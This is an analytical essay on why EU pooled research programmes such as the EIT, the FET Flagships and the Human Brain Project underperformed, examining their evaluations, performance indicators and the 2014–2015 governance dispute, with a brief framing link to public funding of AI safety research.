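# Why multi-country pooled research programmes underperform, and what follows for public funding of AI safety research

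## How pooled research programmes work

In a pooled research programme, several countries fund research under shared goals or rules. The European Union runs the best-known examples. Its Framework Programmes are seven-year budgets for research projects that cross national borders. The recent ones are FP7 (2007–2013), Horizon 2020 (2014–2020, with an initial budget of €77 billion) and Horizon Europe (2021–2027). Within these budgets, and sometimes beside them, the EU has also tried more ambitious schemes, and official evaluators have reported recurring faults in several of them. Their record is relevant to whether governments should pool money for AI safety research, especially alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend and to check that they do.

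### Why governments pool research money

One argument for pooling is that some research is too expensive for a single funder. The European Commission's *FET Flagships* (2014) makes this argument about two research initiatives that the Commission, the EU's executive, expected to cost about €100 million a year each for ten years. It says that neither the Commission nor any single member state could fund an investment of that size alone. Taken literally, this is doubtful, since Germany or France could find €100 million a year. It is easier to believe that neither would choose to, because so much of the benefit would go to other countries.

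Research benefits cross borders because anyone can read a published result. Graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, came out of a laboratory at the University of Manchester in 2004. More than 11,000 patents and patent applications followed, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The European Institute of Innovation and Technology must modify its delivery mechanisms* (2016). The United Kingdom accounted for less than 1% of them and Asian organisations for nearly two thirds. The auditors used the case to show how poorly Europe turns science into products, but it also shows why a government that counts only its own country's gains will spend too little on research. Each country has a better reason to pay if the others that benefit also contribute.

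Governments also hope to avoid paying twice for the same answer. When the Court's auditors asked universities, institutes and firms what held back innovation in the EU, some cited research so fragmented that it led to costly duplication. Pooling probably saves less than it appears to, because rival teams working on the same question check each other's results and try different approaches.

### The common pot and coordinated calls

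Countries can run pooled research programmes in two basic ways. In a common pot, one body holds all the countries' money and awards it to the best proposals, whatever the winner's nationality. In a coordinated call, the countries agree on a topic and a timetable and often rank the proposals together, but each pays only its own researchers.

Suppose three countries put in €10 million each and every project costs €1 million. Of the 30 best proposals, 18 come from country A, eight from B and four from C. A common pot funds all 30. A coordinated call funds only ten from A before A's money runs out, and B and C spend their remaining money on eight of their own lower-ranked proposals. The coordinated call loses some quality, but each treasury can tell its parliament that the money stayed at home. With the common pot, C has paid €10 million and received €4 million. Governments in C's position tend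 to ask for geographic return, a rule or expectation that each country gets back roughly what it pays in.

The EU uses both forms and several mixtures. In ERA-NET Cofund, member states write a joint call for proposals and the Commission tops up the national money. In Article 185 initiatives, the Commission matches what the states put into a joint programme. In Joint Programming Initiatives, the states align their national research programmes and the Commission supports little more than the networking.

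### Four European instruments

The European Innovation Partnerships (EIPs) had no pot. They were supposed to align existing money and priorities without new funding, as Aho, Schwaag Serger and colleagues (2014) explained in *Outriders for European Competitiveness*. The Commission launched the first, on active and healthy ageing, in May 2011, and in 2012 proposed four more, on agriculture, raw materials, water and smart cities. Each was to bring public authorities, firms, researchers and users together on one social problem and get new solutions to market faster. The ageing partnership's main target was to add two years to the average healthy life in the EU by 2020. A steering group of 29 people under two European Commissioners wrote its plan, and the partnership then invited organisations to pledge work towards it. It received almost 600 pledges, which it valued at over €1 billion, all of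 it the pledgers' own money or money they had from elsewhere.

The European Institute of Innovation and Technology (EIT), by contrast, gives grants and does no research itself. The EU created it in 2008 to strengthen the weak links between universities, research institutes and business, and planned to give it about €3 billion for 2008–2020, nine tenths of that after 2013. The EIT, which is based in Budapest, funds Knowledge and Innovation Communities (KICs), large self-governing partnerships of universities, institutes and companies. The first three, on climate, sustainable energy and digital technology, started in 2010 and brought together more than 500 partners. The EIT gave them €460 million between 2010 and 2014, on condition that this covered no more than a quarter of each KIC's total costs. Of the spending on EIT-supported activities, 42% went to innovation projects, 22% to helping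 new businesses, 14% to education and the remaining 22% mainly to administration and overheads.

The FET Flagships, part of the EU's Future and Emerging Technologies (FET) funding line, were its attempt at very large research projects. The Commission called for them in 2009, and the plan gave each Flagship about €1 billion over ten years. The Commission would pay half, which would fund a Core Project run by a fixed group of institutions. National governments and private funders would pay the other half, mostly through Partnering Projects attached to the core. A Flagship thus combined the two forms of pooling, with a common pot for the Core Project and nationally funded work around it.

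The Commission let researchers propose the subjects because a study it had launched in 2010 had identified involving scientific communities as a key to success. It opened a consultation early that year and a call for proposals in July, and received 21 eligible bids. Six became pilots in 2011, each with around €1.5 million and a year to write a detailed plan and look for support. According to *FET Flagships Interim Evaluation* (Carrozza, Brogren and colleagues, 2017), the six finalists submitted full proposals in October 2012, and 25 experts judged them on scientific quality, the soundness of the plan and the likely value to Europe. On 28 January 2013 the Commission announced the winners, graphene and the human brain, and both started work that October. The losing subjects were robot companions, the modelling of social systems, sensors that need no external power and individualised medicine.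 National governments followed the process through a working group of officials in charge of computing research, but did not judge the proposals.

The Human Brain Project, one of those two Flagships, has the best documented and most disputed history. It originally aimed to combine existing knowledge about the brain into a realistic computer model by 2023. It began with 112 partner organisations under a Swiss coordinator. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024) counts more than 500 researchers at 155 institutions in 19 countries over the ten years to 2023. The paper mistakenly describes the project's €607 million as EU funding. The project's closing brochure, *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, gives that figure as a total that includes partners' contributions. The EU supplied €406 million of it, according to *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire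 Human Brain in a Computer*, a 2023 *Nature* article reprinted in Scientific American. The project did not simulate a whole human brain, but it produced detailed brain atlases and EBRAINS, an online platform of data and tools for brain research.

### The path of one euro

A euro that ends up in a KIC laboratory passes through more hands than most. Its route in the years after 2014 ran like this:

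1. A national treasury pays it into the EU budget. Member states contribute mainly in proportion to their national income. Some countries outside the Union, Switzerland among them at times, pay for the right to take part in the research programmes.
2. The European Parliament and the Council, in which national ministers sit, set the seven-year limits and then vote the budget for each year. From this point nobody can say which country the euro came from.
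3. The Commission carries out the budget and passes the EIT its share. Its education and culture department supervised the EIT.
4. The EIT signs a grant agreement with each KIC. The agreement covers one calendar year and includes a plan of everything the KIC intends to do in it.
5. The KIC, which has its own legal entity for the purpose, divides the grant among its partners. For innovation projects it runs an internal competition.
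6. The winning university, institute or company pays the laboratory's staff and bills.

Money passes from the treasury to the laboratory through the Commission, the EIT, the KIC and the university, and each can attach conditions. The university has to report its costs to the KIC, and the KIC has to report them to the EIT. The EIT, private auditors and the Court of Auditors all check those claims.

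The Flagship route was shorter. The Commission's department for digital technology gave the grant directly to each consortium, whose coordinating institution passed the money on to the partners. EU budget rules did not let the Commission commit ten years of funding at once, so it signed a framework agreement with each consortium for the length of Horizon 2020 and invited a new funding proposal about every two years. After a start-up phase under FP7, each Flagship received €89 million for April 2016 to March 2018 and then had to apply again.

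Money for Partnering Projects usually went from a national treasury to a ministry or research agency and then to a laboratory in the same country, without entering the EU budget. Ministries and agencies from more than 20 countries coordinated this spending through FLAG-ERA, a Commission-funded network that ran joint calls on the Flagships' subjects.

### Who evaluates, and how independently

Three kinds of evaluator judge these schemes. The most independent is the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor. Its powers come from the EU treaties, it chooses its own subjects, and it publishes its findings with the Commission's reply, whether or not the Commission agrees with them. For its audit of the EIT, it reviewed the KICs' reported costs for 2010–2014, interviewed officials and partners, and surveyed the 298 partners with valid email addresses, of whom 113 answered in full. Because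 the Court's staff are auditors, they can show whether a scheme's rules serve its stated purpose but are less well placed to judge the quality of the science.

Expert panels know the fields better but are also closer to the Commission, which appoints them, sets their questions, lends them officials and publishes their reports. Esko Aho, a former Finnish prime minister, chaired the seven-member group on the Innovation Partnerships, which included a former Spanish science minister and a former senior official of the German research ministry. The group interviewed more than 50 people, some of them Commission staff. Its remit was to suggest improvements but not to redefine any partnership's objectives. For the 2017 Flagship evaluation, Carrozza and colleagues gathered the views of 48 people, including researchers in the same fields who had no part in the Flagships. The evaluators were asked to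 judge the Flagship as a way of funding research, and they relied on separate reviewers for the science.

The panel that assessed the Human Brain Project in 2024 was the least independent. Its five members came from outside the project, but all had taken part in its periodic reviews, so they were partly judging work they had helped to monitor. They drew on the project's own reports, and the interviewees they name were leading figures in it. The head of the Commission department that had funded the project wrote the foreword. The panel's account may still be accurate, but a panel in this position has more reason to be generous than harsh, so its criticisms deserve more weight than its praise.

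Consultancy firms do much of the remaining work. The Commission hires them to collect data, run surveys and write the studies behind its own formal evaluations. The Commission writes the specification, and its officials comment on the drafts. The firms have no stake in the programmes they study, but they do have an interest in winning the next contract. Their figures are often the most complete available, and many come from the programmes' own reports.

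## What the official evaluations concluded

The evaluators judged these programmes more favourably than the word "underperform" suggests. All four main reports endorsed the idea behind the scheme they evaluated, and none recommended abandoning it. They criticised how the schemes were run and how little the funding had demonstrably achieved so far. The evidence for both the praise and the criticism is thin, for reasons that differ between reports.

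### Four verdicts

Aho and colleagues studied the European Innovation Partnerships between May and December 2013, using interviews, field visits and the available reports and data. They called the partnership model "the right approach" and recommended new partnerships for other social problems. They credited the existing ones with linking research and innovation policy more fully than earlier EU schemes had, and with getting cities, companies and public bodies to work together. Most interviewees liked the absence of new money, and one said that money creates barriers. But the group found that no partnership had advanced far towards its objectives, and warned that continuing in the same way would "yield disappointing results".

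The group probably looked too soon for this to be a fair test. The agriculture partnership had agreed its plan only in July 2013, and the water partnership held its first conference that November, a month before the group finished. Nobody could expect either to have changed farming or water supply by then. The group's praise was just as premature, since it took the "overwhelming response" to some of the calls for pledges as a sign of the partnerships' potential, and pledges are easy to make. Its criticism of the targets is more solid, because evaluators can judge a target as soon as it is set. The water partnership promised to find, test and spread solutions to ten major water problems, which covered practically the whole water industry. Some critics regarded the ageing partnership's target of two extra years of healthy life as an unmeasurable political slogan.

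The European Court of Auditors concluded that the EIT had a valid reason to exist, but that complicated rules and management problems had made it less effective than it should have been. Its audit ran from December 2014 to June 2015 and covered the first five years of the Knowledge and Innovation Communities (KICs). Staff visited the EIT's headquarters, the three KICs' central offices, five of the local centres where partners meet, and seven partners chosen mainly by how much EIT money they had received.

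The auditors agreed that the links the EU had founded the EIT to strengthen were weak, and that too few research results reach the market. They found that no other EU programme had built such a broad European network. Partners valued the KICs' autonomy, market focus and local centres. In the auditors' survey, 86% of respondents agreed that the KICs had offered new opportunities to innovate, almost 80% that they had promoted an entrepreneurial culture, and around 75% that they had created education programmes that produced new kinds of skilled graduates.

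These percentages are probably biased in the KICs' favour. Only 113 of the 546 partners, about a fifth, answered in full. Partners who had benefited from a KIC had more reason to reply, and all partners had an interest in the funding continuing. Answers that went against that interest are more credible, such as those of the almost half who did not believe that the KICs chose projects fairly and openly.

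The auditors found little evidence of tangible results, and the EIT's own assessments were similar. After five years, its reviewers saw only modest progress in two of the three KICs towards joining up education, research and business, which was the scheme's purpose. In 2013 the climate KIC fully met eight of its 18 strategic objectives, partly met seven and missed three.

The Commission accepted the auditors' recommendations, one of them only in part, but defended the EIT's record. It reasonably argued that five years of data was not enough to determine the return on an investment in innovation. It also argued that the EIT's indicators, together with reviews by staff and outside experts, gave "a very informative picture" of how the KICs were doing. The indicators, discussed below, make this second claim hard to believe.

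The panel on the FET Flagships was more positive. Carrozza and colleagues, who covered October 2013 to October 2016 and met formally three times, judged the Flagships "good value for money" and recommended launching more. The scientific reviewers they relied on had praised the Graphene Flagship for an exceptionally large number of very good papers and for clear progress in technology. For example, its researchers built light detectors for optical communications that were about as sensitive as the standard silicon ones, covered a wider range of wavelengths, and were simpler and cheaper to make. The Human Brain Project had lost time to its early disputes, and the quality of its work was uneven, but it had produced prototype computer chips reportedly ahead of anything else in the field, and three of its six online platforms were ready for their first users.

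The same panel thought it too early to assess the Flagships' efficiency in detail, and wrote that the benefit of running them at EU level had "yet to be fully demonstrated". This is hard to reconcile with its judgement that they were "good value for money". Knowing whether €1 billion was well spent requires some idea of what else it could have bought. The panel based its judgement on the quality of the research and its potential for innovation, which shows only that the money bought something good.

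### What the Human Brain Project delivered

The 2024 assessment of the Human Brain Project was the most favourable of the four, and it came at the end of the programme, when there were finished results to judge. Pipa and colleagues concluded that the project had established a new, digital way of doing neuroscience and had built a lasting research infrastructure, EBRAINS. Whether the project succeeded depends heavily on which of its aims it is judged by.

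The original grant proposal promised to build a computing infrastructure for brain research and, through it, "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". After a mediation in 2015, the project narrowed its goals and the infrastructure, EBRAINS, became its main product. The panel treated the infrastructure as the project's specific objective, and by that standard the project did well. By the end, EBRAINS offered about 160 tools that work together and more than 1,000 datasets, and the Commission had granted another €38 million to develop its services until 2026.

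The project fell far short of its original aim. The panel acknowledged that its whole-brain models could not yet represent functions such as cognition. Work on linking the behaviour of cells to the behaviour of a person was still at an early stage, and simulating large networks cell by cell took more computing power than most researchers could get. But the aim was so ambitious that the shortfall may be due more to the aim itself than to the pooling of funds.

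The brain atlas is probably the most secure result. Researchers cut donated brains into slices a fiftieth of a millimetre thick, stained and photographed them, and assembled the images into three-dimensional maps of how cells are arranged. The atlas now holds more than 200 maps, which draw on several brains and so show how much the position of each area varies between people. One component, BigBrain, is a reconstruction of a single brain at close to the resolution of individual cells. It came out in 2013, the year the project began, which means much of the work on it predates the project.

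The result closest to helping patients is a method for planning epilepsy surgery. For a patient whose seizures do not respond to drugs, researchers use brain scans to build a simplified model of that person's brain. They adjust the model until it matches electrode recordings of the patient's seizures, then use it to identify where the seizures seem to start. Surgeons can use this to decide where to operate. A clinical trial in 13 French hospitals, expected to include 356 patients, was testing whether the method improves surgical outcomes. No results were available when the panel wrote, so it could praise the method's promise but not its effect on patients.

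The project also worked on neuromorphic computers, whose chips imitate networks of nerve cells and use little energy. Its two systems, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, came out of earlier British and EU projects. The project paid for much of the software that turned them into services for outside researchers, and it supported a second generation of both. This is useful work that ordinary research grants often neglect, and it is a better argument for a large programme than the chips themselves.

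The panel was less impressed with other parts of the project. In the early years, the research on human cognition produced almost 150 papers but no major breakthroughs, mainly because the teams made little use of the project's shared resources. The work on brain-inspired AI was fragmented, and few of its products had reached EBRAINS. The robotics teams had no overall strategy. Few people used the project's platform for sharing hospital data. These criticisms are credible because they come from evaluators so close to the project. They also concern integration, which was the main reason for having one large project instead of many small ones.

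That weakness lessened over time, as the project concentrated on fewer topics and set up "co-design" projects, in which scientists and engineers specified tools together. The panel found these much more successful than the earlier work. It argued that smaller projects, which usually have one or two main disciplines, could not have combined so many fields. This is plausible, but the panel did not compare the project with smaller ones.

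### How the programmes measured success

When Aho and colleagues reported, most of the Innovation Partnerships did not yet have a process for monitoring their progress. The EIT and the Flagships tracked theirs with key performance indicators (KPIs), numbers chosen in advance to measure results. The EIT's indicators were worse. The six core ones covered the attractiveness of its courses, new graduates, business ideas supported, start-ups created, transfers of knowledge, and new or improved products brought to market. The European Court of Auditors found that the EIT had not defined them clearly and had changed their meaning over time, sometimes mid-year, so the KICs had to revise figures they had already collected. For example, a KIC needed proof of a first customer or of "a potential first customer" to count a start-up, and each KIC interpreted this rule in its own way.

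In 2014 the three KICs reported 90 start-ups, more than 400 supported business ideas and 71 new or improved products. These figures are hard to judge because the start-up indicator counts a company of two people the same as one of two hundred, and creating companies can be much easier in some industries than in others. The figures also cover all activity, including any that would have happened without the KIC. An external evaluation pointed out several of these faults in 2011, and the auditors found that they remained four years later. By then the EIT was using the core indicators to allocate part of the KICs' funding competitively, which gave each KIC a reason to count generously.

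The Flagships' indicators were clearer but not much more useful. They were counts of papers, PhD students and contacts with industry, which almost any large research grant will generate. Both Flagships met their targets and beat some of them. Carrozza and colleagues welcomed this but called some of the indicators "very traditional". They wanted to know how many papers crossed disciplines, whether companies outside the consortium licensed the results, and how many unpromising lines of work the Flagships had dropped. The count of contacts with industry also did not distinguish companies that did research from those that had joined to monitor the field, of which the Graphene Flagship had several.

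The Human Brain Project exceeded its targets on nine of 15 indicators and met exactly or missed the other six. Most of its successes were in the number of institutions that used EBRAINS or contributed data and models to it. By September 2023, the project had counted 8,475 EBRAINS users from about 1,500 institutions. Pipa and colleagues called these returning users in one place, but warned in another that the figures did not separate out people who had logged in only once. They also did not know exactly how many users came from outside the project. The panel argued that even a much lower number would be high for so new a platform, but without knowing how many people came back, it is hard to tell whether researchers depend on EBRAINS or tried it and left.

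Similarly, the project listed 12 granted patents, but these cover only nine inventions, because three protect the same epilepsy method in different jurisdictions and two protect the same way of indexing data. The panel thought this record was difficult to compare with those of other countries' brain research programmes, because they had not published equivalent data.

Poor indicators weaken the criticism of these schemes as much as the praise. The auditors' finding that few impacts of the EIT were visible reflects its reporting as well as its achievements. A KIC that had changed how European energy companies hire engineers would have looked no better on these measures than one that had run some courses and helped a few students register companies. The EIT deserves blame for being unable to show what it had achieved after €460 million, but that does not mean it achieved little.

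### The missing comparison

Even with perfect indicators, an evaluator would face the harder problem of estimating what would have happened without the programme. Some of the 90 start-ups would have existed anyway, and some of the Flagships' papers would have appeared under national grants. The auditors noted that nobody had assessed the EIT's effect on business creation. The Commission replied that the students, start-ups and business ideas the EIT had helped to create showed that its model worked, but this assumes the effect that nobody had assessed.

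A pooled programme can be compared with no programme, or with the same money spent separately by each country or on many single teams. The second comparison matters more to a government that has already decided to pay for research and is choosing how. It is also harder to make, because the laboratories that get into large international consortia tend to be strong already, so their papers might attract more citations even without the consortium.

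Economists have a good method for the first comparison. When a funder scores applications and pays for those above a line, the applicants just above and just below it are nearly alike, so most of the later difference between them must come from the grant. In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011), Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren applied this method to applications made between 1980 and 2000 for standard grants from the National Institutes of Health, the US government's main funder of medical research. A grant of about $1.7 million led to roughly one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. They think this is probably because many rejected applicants found money elsewhere.

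Those grants came from one government and went mostly to single teams, so the 7% cannot be carried over to a Flagship, though the explanation for it might be. A strong European laboratory that fails to win EU money can usually apply to its national funder. When it can, an evaluation that credits the EU programme with everything the laboratory produced will greatly overstate the programme's effect. But a national funder could hardly have replaced something like EBRAINS, which needed data and computing centres in several countries. A pooled programme is therefore likely to add more through shared tools than through papers.

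The method needs many applicants, and the Flagship competition had only six finalists. But the four losing finalists had planned their programmes as fully as the winners, so they would still have allowed a rough comparison. An evaluator could have asked how much of their planned work went ahead with other funding, how much was scaled back, and how much never happened. Neither Flagship panel's method included this. Carrozza and colleagues consulted outside researchers, who could give their opinion of the Flagships but could not say what their fields would have looked like without them. The KICs also chose their innovation projects by competition, so the EIT could have tracked the rejected proposals as well as the winning ones.

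None of the four evaluations estimates what a programme's money would have produced otherwise, so they cannot show whether the programme produced more or less than that. They can support claims about directly visible faults, such as vague targets, late contracts or teams that ignored each other's work.

### The 2025 evaluation of Horizon Europe

Newer evidence is more positive but has many of the same limits. An annex to the European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025) covers EIT InnoEnergy, the sustainable energy KIC, which received €760 million from the EIT between 2010 and 2024. The evaluators considered it on track to meet its objectives, and an external study they drew on judged it extremely successful at creating businesses. Between 2014 and 2023 it supported 692 start-ups and growing companies against a target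 of 555, and brought 358 innovations to market against a target of 302. The companies it supported attracted €5.7 billion in investment, almost three times the target.

These numbers are substantial and contrast sharply with the auditors' doubts in 2016. InnoEnergy is arguably the best case for the KIC model. The KIC reported the figures itself and the EIT checked them, but some details raise doubts. The number of innovations reaching the market rose from 21 in 2020 to 149 in 2021 and 2022 combined, but the EIT had revised its indicators in the meantime, which may explain some of the increase. The evaluators wrote that the number of graduates had risen continuously since 2014, but by their own table it peaked at 275 in 2019, fell to 205 in 2020, and stood at 188 in 2023. The apparent rise comes from a column that combines two years.

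An indicator of money raised also does not fall when a company fails. Northvolt, a battery manufacturer and one of InnoEnergy's best-known investments, filed for bankruptcy in November 2024. Anyone who backs risky companies will see some of them fail, so this does not discredit InnoEnergy, but the €5.7 billion of investment measures investors' confidence at the time rather than what the companies achieved with the money.

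The larger claims rest on forecasts. The European Commission reported that InnoEnergy's companies would save 1.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2030, but the same annex also gave a figure of 2.1 billion tonnes, which came from adding up the companies' own submissions. InnoEnergy's impact report for 2022 listed €9.1 billion of savings in energy costs, apparently as a forecast. By 2023, InnoEnergy had helped to save an estimated €12.8 million at most.

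The evaluators also cited a survey of start-ups on the effects of InnoEnergy's support. Of 29 respondents, six reported no revenue growth as a result, four reported growth of less than 5%, and 19 reported growth ranging from 5% to more than 50%. Ten said the support had sustained no jobs, and only eight said it had sustained ten or more. InnoEnergy claimed more than 39,000 direct and indirect jobs by 2022, an average of over 50 per supported company. A few large employers could explain the gap, and so could a generous count of indirect jobs. The survey is small and relies on founders' guesses about cause and effect, but it does at least cover the difference the programme made.

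Other parts of Horizon Europe show the same gap between results and projections. *The added value of Horizon Europe's Pillar 3*, by SwissCore, the Swiss research community's office in Brussels, summarises an expert study of the programme's innovation schemes. It reports 867 innovations in 2021 and 2022, just over 525 full-time jobs created so far, and up to 63,000 more projected by 2033–2034. Companies that won money from the Accelerator, a competitive EU scheme for individual firms, increased their staff by 35% and their revenue by 68% within two years. Firms that win such a competition are likely to be growing already, so we can't tell how much of this growth the funding caused without comparing them to the firms that lost.

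The evaluation's general findings on pooling concern the European Partnerships, Horizon Europe's joint programmes with governments, industry and other funders, which include the KICs. ERA-LEARN's *European Partnerships in the Interim Evaluation of Horizon Europe*, a digest from the EU-funded support service for these programmes, describes the evaluation's overall tone as positive. The partnerships had built long-lasting networks. Two supporting studies suggested that they had improved coordination in some fields and that member states had significantly increased their public funding as a result. Partners contributed about €0.62 for each euro of EU money, compared with €0.09 in the rest of the programme. However, the EU sets up partnerships partly to collect such contributions, and a contribution does not always mean extra research.

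The evaluators also found complexity, bureaucracy and a shortage of resources, and thought that small companies and countries with weaker research systems still had trouble taking part. Their complaint about measurement was similar to the auditors' nine years earlier. Data quality varied greatly between types of partnership and some partnerships improvised their reporting, which made them harder to evaluate. According to ERA-LEARN, the evaluation proposes making a common monitoring system a condition for launching any partnership, and publishing full membership lists so that outsiders can check whether partners contribute the research they are legally obliged to.

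## Choosing the goal: the dispute over the Human Brain Project

A pooled programme with clear indicators and generous partners can still get into trouble if the researchers it depends on reject its goal, as happened to the Human Brain Project. Within 18 months of its start in October 2013, hundreds of neuroscientists had threatened to boycott it and its board had removed the three people who ran it. Both sides put their arguments in writing, and a committee with members from inside and outside the project then examined them, so we know a good deal about what went wrong.

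### The promise to simulate a brain

The project grew out of the ambitions of Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL). In 2005 he founded the Blue Brain Project with the computer company IBM to simulate a small piece of a rat's brain, a column of about 100,000 nerve cells. In a 2009 talk he said that within ten years a supercomputer could simulate the human brain, with its 86 billion nerve cells and 100 trillion connections, and that the model might be conscious. Stefan Theil's 2015 Scientific American article *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* lists other benefits Markram suggested would follow, including new drugs, fewer animal experiments, a better understanding of Alzheimer's disease and robots that could think.

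Many neuroscientists doubted this before the EU chose the project. Waldrop's *$1.3B 'Brain in a Box' Project Faces Skepticism* describes a meeting in Bern in January 2012, when the project was one of six finalists. Markram faced a barrage of sceptical comments there from his colleagues, one of whom called the plan "crap".

The sceptics had two main objections. The first was that scientists did not know enough to build the simulation. Frégnac and Laurent (2014), in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*, pointed out that nobody had a detailed map of the connections between nerve cells, a common format for the data, or specific hypotheses for the simulation to test. The second was that even a perfect simulation might explain very little, just as copying a computer's hardware atom by atom would not reveal how its software works. More time and money could in principle resolve the first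 objection but not the second.

Frégnac and Laurent had joined the project. They explained that they and others did so despite disagreeing with parts of the proposal and some of the promises used to sell it, because another opportunity of this size seemed unlikely and they trusted the participants to work out the details together. The project's plans initially included more than 240 laboratories. The Commission's selection criteria included the size of the scientific community involved, and laboratories with private doubts counted towards that as much as enthusiastic ones. The number of partners was therefore weak evidence of how many neuroscientists accepted the goal.

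The 25 experts who chose the winners were also badly placed to notice the disagreement. According to Scientific American, at least one was a neuroscientist and the rest came from other fields. This was hard to avoid in a competition that also included proposals on graphene and robots, but it meant that most of the jury had to take the neuroscience largely on trust. The Commission never published the jurors' names, saying this would protect them from personal and professional repercussions, so neuroscientists could not check how much expertise in their field the jury had.

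### The cut and the open letter

In April 2014, six months after the project started, its leaders announced plans to sharply reduce experimental neuroscience in the second phase. At the end of May the executive committee decided to drop the subproject on cognitive neuroscience, which studies how the brain produces abilities such as memory and decision-making. The committee consisted of Markram, the neuroscientist Richard Frackowiak and the physicist Karlheinz Meier.

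Stanislas Dehaene, a leading French neuroscientist who ran the subproject, withdrew from the second phase on 30 May. He told Nature (*Row hits flagship brain plan*) that he was dismayed by the bureaucracy and the lack of transparent, democratic review, and that the project had not needed rewriting so soon. The subproject's other lead researchers left too, 18 in all. The new plan also ended research on monkeys and other primates. Most of the remaining neuroscience was simulations, brain atlases and a large system for processing existing data. Frégnac and Laurent thought this looked like a costly extension of the Blue Brain Project. They complained that the organisers had attracted well-funded laboratories for their credibility and data and were now pushing them out.

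On 7 July 2014 about 150 scientists sent the Commission an *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). They wrote that the project was "not on course" and its approach too narrow, and that they expected an honest review to find substantial failures in its governance. They wanted the coming review to be open, with the reviewers' names published, and they wanted some of the reviewers to join an external steering committee that would make sure their recommendations were carried out. Otherwise, they wanted the Commission and the member states to redirect the money to ordinary grants for individual neuroscientists. If the Commission did neither, they would refuse to apply for Partnering Projects.

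More than 500 people signed within three days, according to Science|Business' *Brainstorm* (2014), and more than 800 eventually signed. The signatories included Edvard and May-Britt Moser, who won a Nobel Prize in October 2014.

The signatories had personal interests in the dispute, since some had lost their places in the project and many would have benefited from more money for individual grants. But some had never been connected with the project, and Dehaene, who had one of the strongest personal grievances, did not sign. Their threat of a boycott was serious because the Partnering Projects were to bring in about half of the budget, mostly through competitive national grants that researchers would have to apply for. A boycott would have left the project short of both money and data.

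### What the mediators found

In September 2014 the project's board of directors set up a mediation process. Wolfgang Marquardt chaired its committee of 27 scientists and research managers. He headed the Jülich research centre in Germany, a partner in the project that ran one of its supercomputers. At least one committee member, the neuroscientist Peter Dayan of University College London, had signed the critics' open letter. Despite these ties to both sides, all but two members agreed with the critics on almost every point, which makes their report hard to dismiss as the work of one faction.

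The board voted to dissolve the executive committee on 26 February 2015, after receiving the final report but before its publication, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project* (2015). The directors took over its three members' responsibilities.

The Commission's own reviewers reported in early March. Grant's *Human Brain Project Reviewed* quotes their call for "simple, fair, and transparent" decision-making and their warning to avoid "at all costs" creating unrealistic expectations. They gave the project until June to improve. A presentation by the Human Brain Project (2015) described the review as positive.

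The mediators' report came out on 19 March 2015, according to Research Professional News. Pipa and colleagues date it to March 2014, which would be four months before the letter that prompted it.

The mediators found that Markram and two other scientists controlled the board of directors, and with it the distribution of money among the partners. They also found that several board members, including Markram, ran projects that benefited from the board's funding decisions, and that he belonged to all the advisory boards he reported to. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Brain Program Mired in Crisis* adds, from the same report, that he sat on every body that took or carried out decisions and appointed members of the management team. His presence on all these bodies weakened their ability to check one another. Dayan told Scientific American that he could not remember a project of this size being so badly run.

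On the science, the mediators called the project "visionary" but "overly ambitious" about simulating the whole brain and about benefits for patients, as the World Economic Forum's *What will we learn from the Human Brain Project* (2015) reported. They fully backed the work on data and computing tools. They also thought that dropping cognitive neuroscience had damaged the project by its own standards, because a team that simulates a brain has to check the result against what real brains do. Their six main scientific recommendations were:

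1. Adopt one set of concrete objectives that the project could achieve in the time it had.
2. Concentrate on a smaller number of priorities.
3. Build several models that complement each other and cover different scales of the brain, along with the computing platforms to run them.
4. Bring cognitive neuroscience back, together with systems neuroscience, which studies how networks of nerve cells work together.
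5. Reserve part of the budget for open calls, so that researchers outside the project could join.
6. Describe the project's mission and objectives clearly and faithfully.

The third recommendation would have changed the project most. A single simulation of the whole brain requires everyone to accept one theory of how to study it, whereas several models can accommodate researchers who disagree. The recommendations were difficult to combine, because the second would have reduced the project's work while the fourth and fifth would have added work and participants. The mediators also warned that the project already faced reduced EU funding, widening scientific goals and national agencies reluctant to contribute.

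### What the project changed

The project accepted the report in full. A 22-member governing board replaced the executive committee, and Christoph Ebell became executive director. Markram lost his position in the executive leadership, and the project's managers told him not to speak to the press. A working group that included directors from CERN and the European Space Agency helped prepare a new structure. The new structure put a board of stakeholders at the top, gave executive management and scientific leadership to separate bodies, and included outside scientists as advisers.

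The project also invited proposals in systems and cognitive neuroscience in May 2015 and selected four, worth €8 million in total. This was about a tenth of its core budget, a real concession but a small one for a project about the human brain. Ebell said that every group, including Markram's, would have to reapply for funding every two years.

The project handled the first recommendation less well. According to Carrozza and colleagues, the revised scientific aim was "a multilevel integrated understanding of the human brain and its diseases". This aim no longer committed the project to a simulation, but it was not concrete, and no project was likely to achieve it by 2023. The other revised aim, to build a European infrastructure for brain research, was much closer to what the mediators had asked for, and it led to EBRAINS.

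Zachary Mainen, a neuroscientist in Lisbon who had helped to organise the critics' letter, told Science|Business that the changes were a move in the right direction but "may not go far enough" (*Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project*, 2015). In September 2015, six months after the mediators reported, the project had still not published the new agreement with the Commission that would set out its plans. Dayan said that until it did, nobody could tell whether the new managers had kept the project's commitments.

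People inside the project were more satisfied. Katrin Amunts, one of its senior neuroscientists, told the Helmholtz Association that the restructuring had served the project well. In a presentation to national research funders, Ebell (2016) acknowledged that the project had faced "existential challenges" but called it a "self-improving system". That description is generous, since the project had improved mainly because outsiders threatened to withhold money and data.

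### The project's defence

BBC News' *Neuroscientists attack 'off-course' human brain project* reported that Markram called the criticism "premature" and compared it to the backlash against the Human Genome Project, the international effort to sequence human DNA. He told Nature that the critics were a minority of participants and that accusations of secrecy were "entirely groundless". Meier said his computing section was happy and suggested that biologists might be less accustomed than physicists to projects of this size. In late September 2014, Markram told about 400 participants in Heidelberg that the plan was going remarkably well and that some subprojects were ahead of schedule, according to Swissinfo.

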